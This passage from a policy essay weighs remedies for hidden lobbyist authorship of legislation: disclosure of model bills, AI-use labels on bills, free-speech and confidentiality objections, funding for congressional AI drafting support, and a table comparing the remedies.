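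The rule would miss wording that a legislator's chatbot had picked up from the association's published model bill. An AI-use label would help here, because a reporter who saw it would know that matching text was not proof of lobbying.

### Objections to disclosure

Small groups could find disclosure harder than large ones. Missouri's bill would also have put the largest burden on groups that decide things democratically, because everyone who voted to adopt a model bill would have had to provide a financial interest statement. A national tenants' federation that adopted one at a convention with 200 delegates could have had to collect 200 statements, while a company that left the decision to three executives would have needed three.

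If the rule required only the text, the date and the recipient, any group that can send an email could comply in a few minutes. Exempting small groups seems less wise, because a company could pass its text through a small group that it funds. It would be better to require this short disclosure from small groups too, along with the name of any donor who paid for the draft.

Free speech is a more serious objection. Rick Esenberg, president of the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, opposed Taylor's approach, arguing that people should be free to tell the legislature what to do without going through "a bunch of regulatory hurdles." He also thought it was wrong to single out ALEC. The text of the 2018 bill covers model legislation from any side, including progressive groups, although Taylor called her proposal the ALEC Transparency Act.

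His general point is a good argument against broad wording. Taylor's bill would have expanded the definition of lobbying to include "disseminating" model legislation to an official. A think tank that already employs a lobbyist might then have had to report sending every legislator a book of proposals that anyone could read online. People also have a constitutional right to petition the government, and some, such as an employee who proposes a law against something their employer does, have good reason to do it anonymously.

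American courts have treated paid lobbying differently from other political speech. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law after reading it to cover direct communication with members of Congress. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign literature in a case over leaflets about a school tax. Courts would therefore probably uphold a rule requiring paid lobbyists to disclose when they give a legislator a draft, but probably not a rule covering every citizen who suggests a sentence, which would be a bad idea even if it were legal.

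Legislators have their own reasons for keeping drafts secret. A member may ask counsel for three versions of a bill and reject two that would have been unpopular. If opponents could read all three, the member might stop asking for alternatives. The US Constitution also protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work, and many state constitutions have similar clauses, so an outside regulator could not easily force them to explain a draft. A chamber can enforce its own rules, but its members would have to judge colleagues for something many of them do.

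Publishing only who supplied the text that ended up in the bill would meet most of this concern, but it would lose part of what makes Wisconsin's files useful, because emails in them contradicted a governor's public account. So it may be worth opening the files after a bill becomes law, when disclosure can no longer spoil a negotiation. That would be too late for the vote on the bill but in time for the next election or an attempt at repeal.

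The last objection is that nobody will read the labels. No study seems to have tested whether people read such labels on bills. The best evidence that labels could matter comes from Thomas Murt, the Pennsylvania legislator who said he would reconsider two of the 72 model bills he had signed on to. Most voters will never look at a bill analysis, but a label can still work if an opposing group, a reporter or a potential co-sponsor reads it. A searchable database would serve these readers better than a line in a fiscal note.

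AI-use labels have a worse problem, because most bills may soon qualify for one. If 95 bills in 100 carry the label, readers will learn almost nothing from it about any of them. While labels are still rare, they may draw too much attention to the use of AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash in October 2026 after citing Google's Gemini to support his view on who should attend cabinet meetings, NPR reported. A public argument about chatbots might benefit the apartment owners' association by drawing attention away from the 60-day grace period.

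### More public help with drafting

Giving legislators more help of their own avoids all these objections. It could make them less dependent on source groups, though it would not expose hidden ones. More lawyers would also shorten the wait for legal review, which most affects members without allies in the leadership. In the simple queue, with 95 requests a week and capacity for 100, adding a tenth more capacity would cut the average delay from eight hours to under three. But new lawyers need about two years of training, so a legislature has to hire them before the backlog develops.

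The amounts under discussion in Congress are small. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson (2026) asked the House for $1 million to set up a nonpartisan office that would start with six people and train members and staff to use AI. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that runs such training, and told the House that staff in every training session feel behind and unsure what the rules permit.

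Wilson also asked for $650,000 to let eight agencies that support Congress test AI tools, including $50,000 for House counsel. Another $500,000 would speed up security reviews of new tools, which sometimes take more than a year. The three requests total $2.15 million. Meta spent more than two and a half times that amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

The Library of Congress wanted $5.4 million for its own AI platform, partly to analyze legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members and their staff. In Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), Acting Librarian Robert Newlen warned that without the platform, "we will be left behind, as will Congress." Wilson thought the research service's demand for perfect accuracy would leave an expensive platform unused. The service had tested AI on bill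 summaries for years, and thousands of bills still had no summary. Wilson also advised against buying custom models through long contracts, because they would be out of date on delivery.

A research service that invents a statute loses the trust that makes it useful, but its staff can check a draft before releasing it, as they would check a junior colleague's. Buying everything from commercial suppliers would leave Congress dependent on companies that lobby it.

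A legislature could build its own drafting tool without training its own model. It would control the instructions, the library of current law and the records, and the tool would run on commercial models that the legislature could replace at any time. Wilson's proposed fund would require agencies to compare at least two platforms. A drafting tool could do the same for each bill and show a member where the drafts from two companies' models differed.

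Before drafting the tenant-screening bill, such a tool could prompt the member to specify which landlords the law should cover and whether tenants can sue. It could flag passages that resemble known model bills and list who would benefit from each exemption. Every member would get this help, including a newcomer with no staff. The tool should belong to nonpartisan counsel, and members' use of it should be as confidential as a conversation with one of the lawyers. If the majority's leaders could read the minority's drafts, minority members would go back to using Grok at home.

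Members could still avoid the tool, or paste a lobbyist's text into it and ask for new wording. It would mainly help by giving a better alternative to members who use lobbyists' drafts because they have nothing else.

Legislatures that need more staff may buy software instead because it is cheaper. Suppose a state with 105 legislators, the size of South Dakota's legislature, hired one researcher for every five members at $80,000 each. The researchers would cost about $1.7 million a year, while chatbot licenses for all 105 members at $30 a month would cost under $38,000. A legislature might reasonably start with the licenses, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce the use of model bills, and a chatbot can't call the housing agency to ask whether a law would work.

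The table compares the remedies by the risks they would reduce. "Outside drafts" refers to legislators' dependence on text from organized interests.

| Remedy | Hidden source group | Unnoticed microlegislation | Errors in AI drafts | Outside drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal lobbying reports | Show who lobbied, not who wrote | Usually too late | No effect | No effect |
| Missouri and New Hampshire proposals | Work if the sponsor is open or someone has the original | Miss text written for one state | No effect | Might deter some sponsors |
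| Taylor's Wisconsin bill | Shows who distributes models, not which bill used them | Little effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Open drafting files | Work unless staff rewrite the text first | Help if someone looks in time | Little effect | Little effect |
| California's named sponsors | Show who wanted the bill, if the author is open | Miss later amendments | No effect | Unknown |
| German footprint | Covers government bills | Misses amendments in parliament | No effect | Little effect |
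| Lobbyists file the text they supply | Works even after rewording | Works if there is time before the vote | No effect | Might deter some sponsors |
| House AI guidance | No effect | No effect | Little effect without enforcement | No effect |
| Krell amendment | No effect | No effect | Depends on the final wording | No effect |
| More counsel and staff | Little effect | More people to read amendments | Strong effect | Probably reduces it |
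| Legislature's own drafting tool | Could flag known models | Could flag narrow exemptions | Some effect | Might reduce it |
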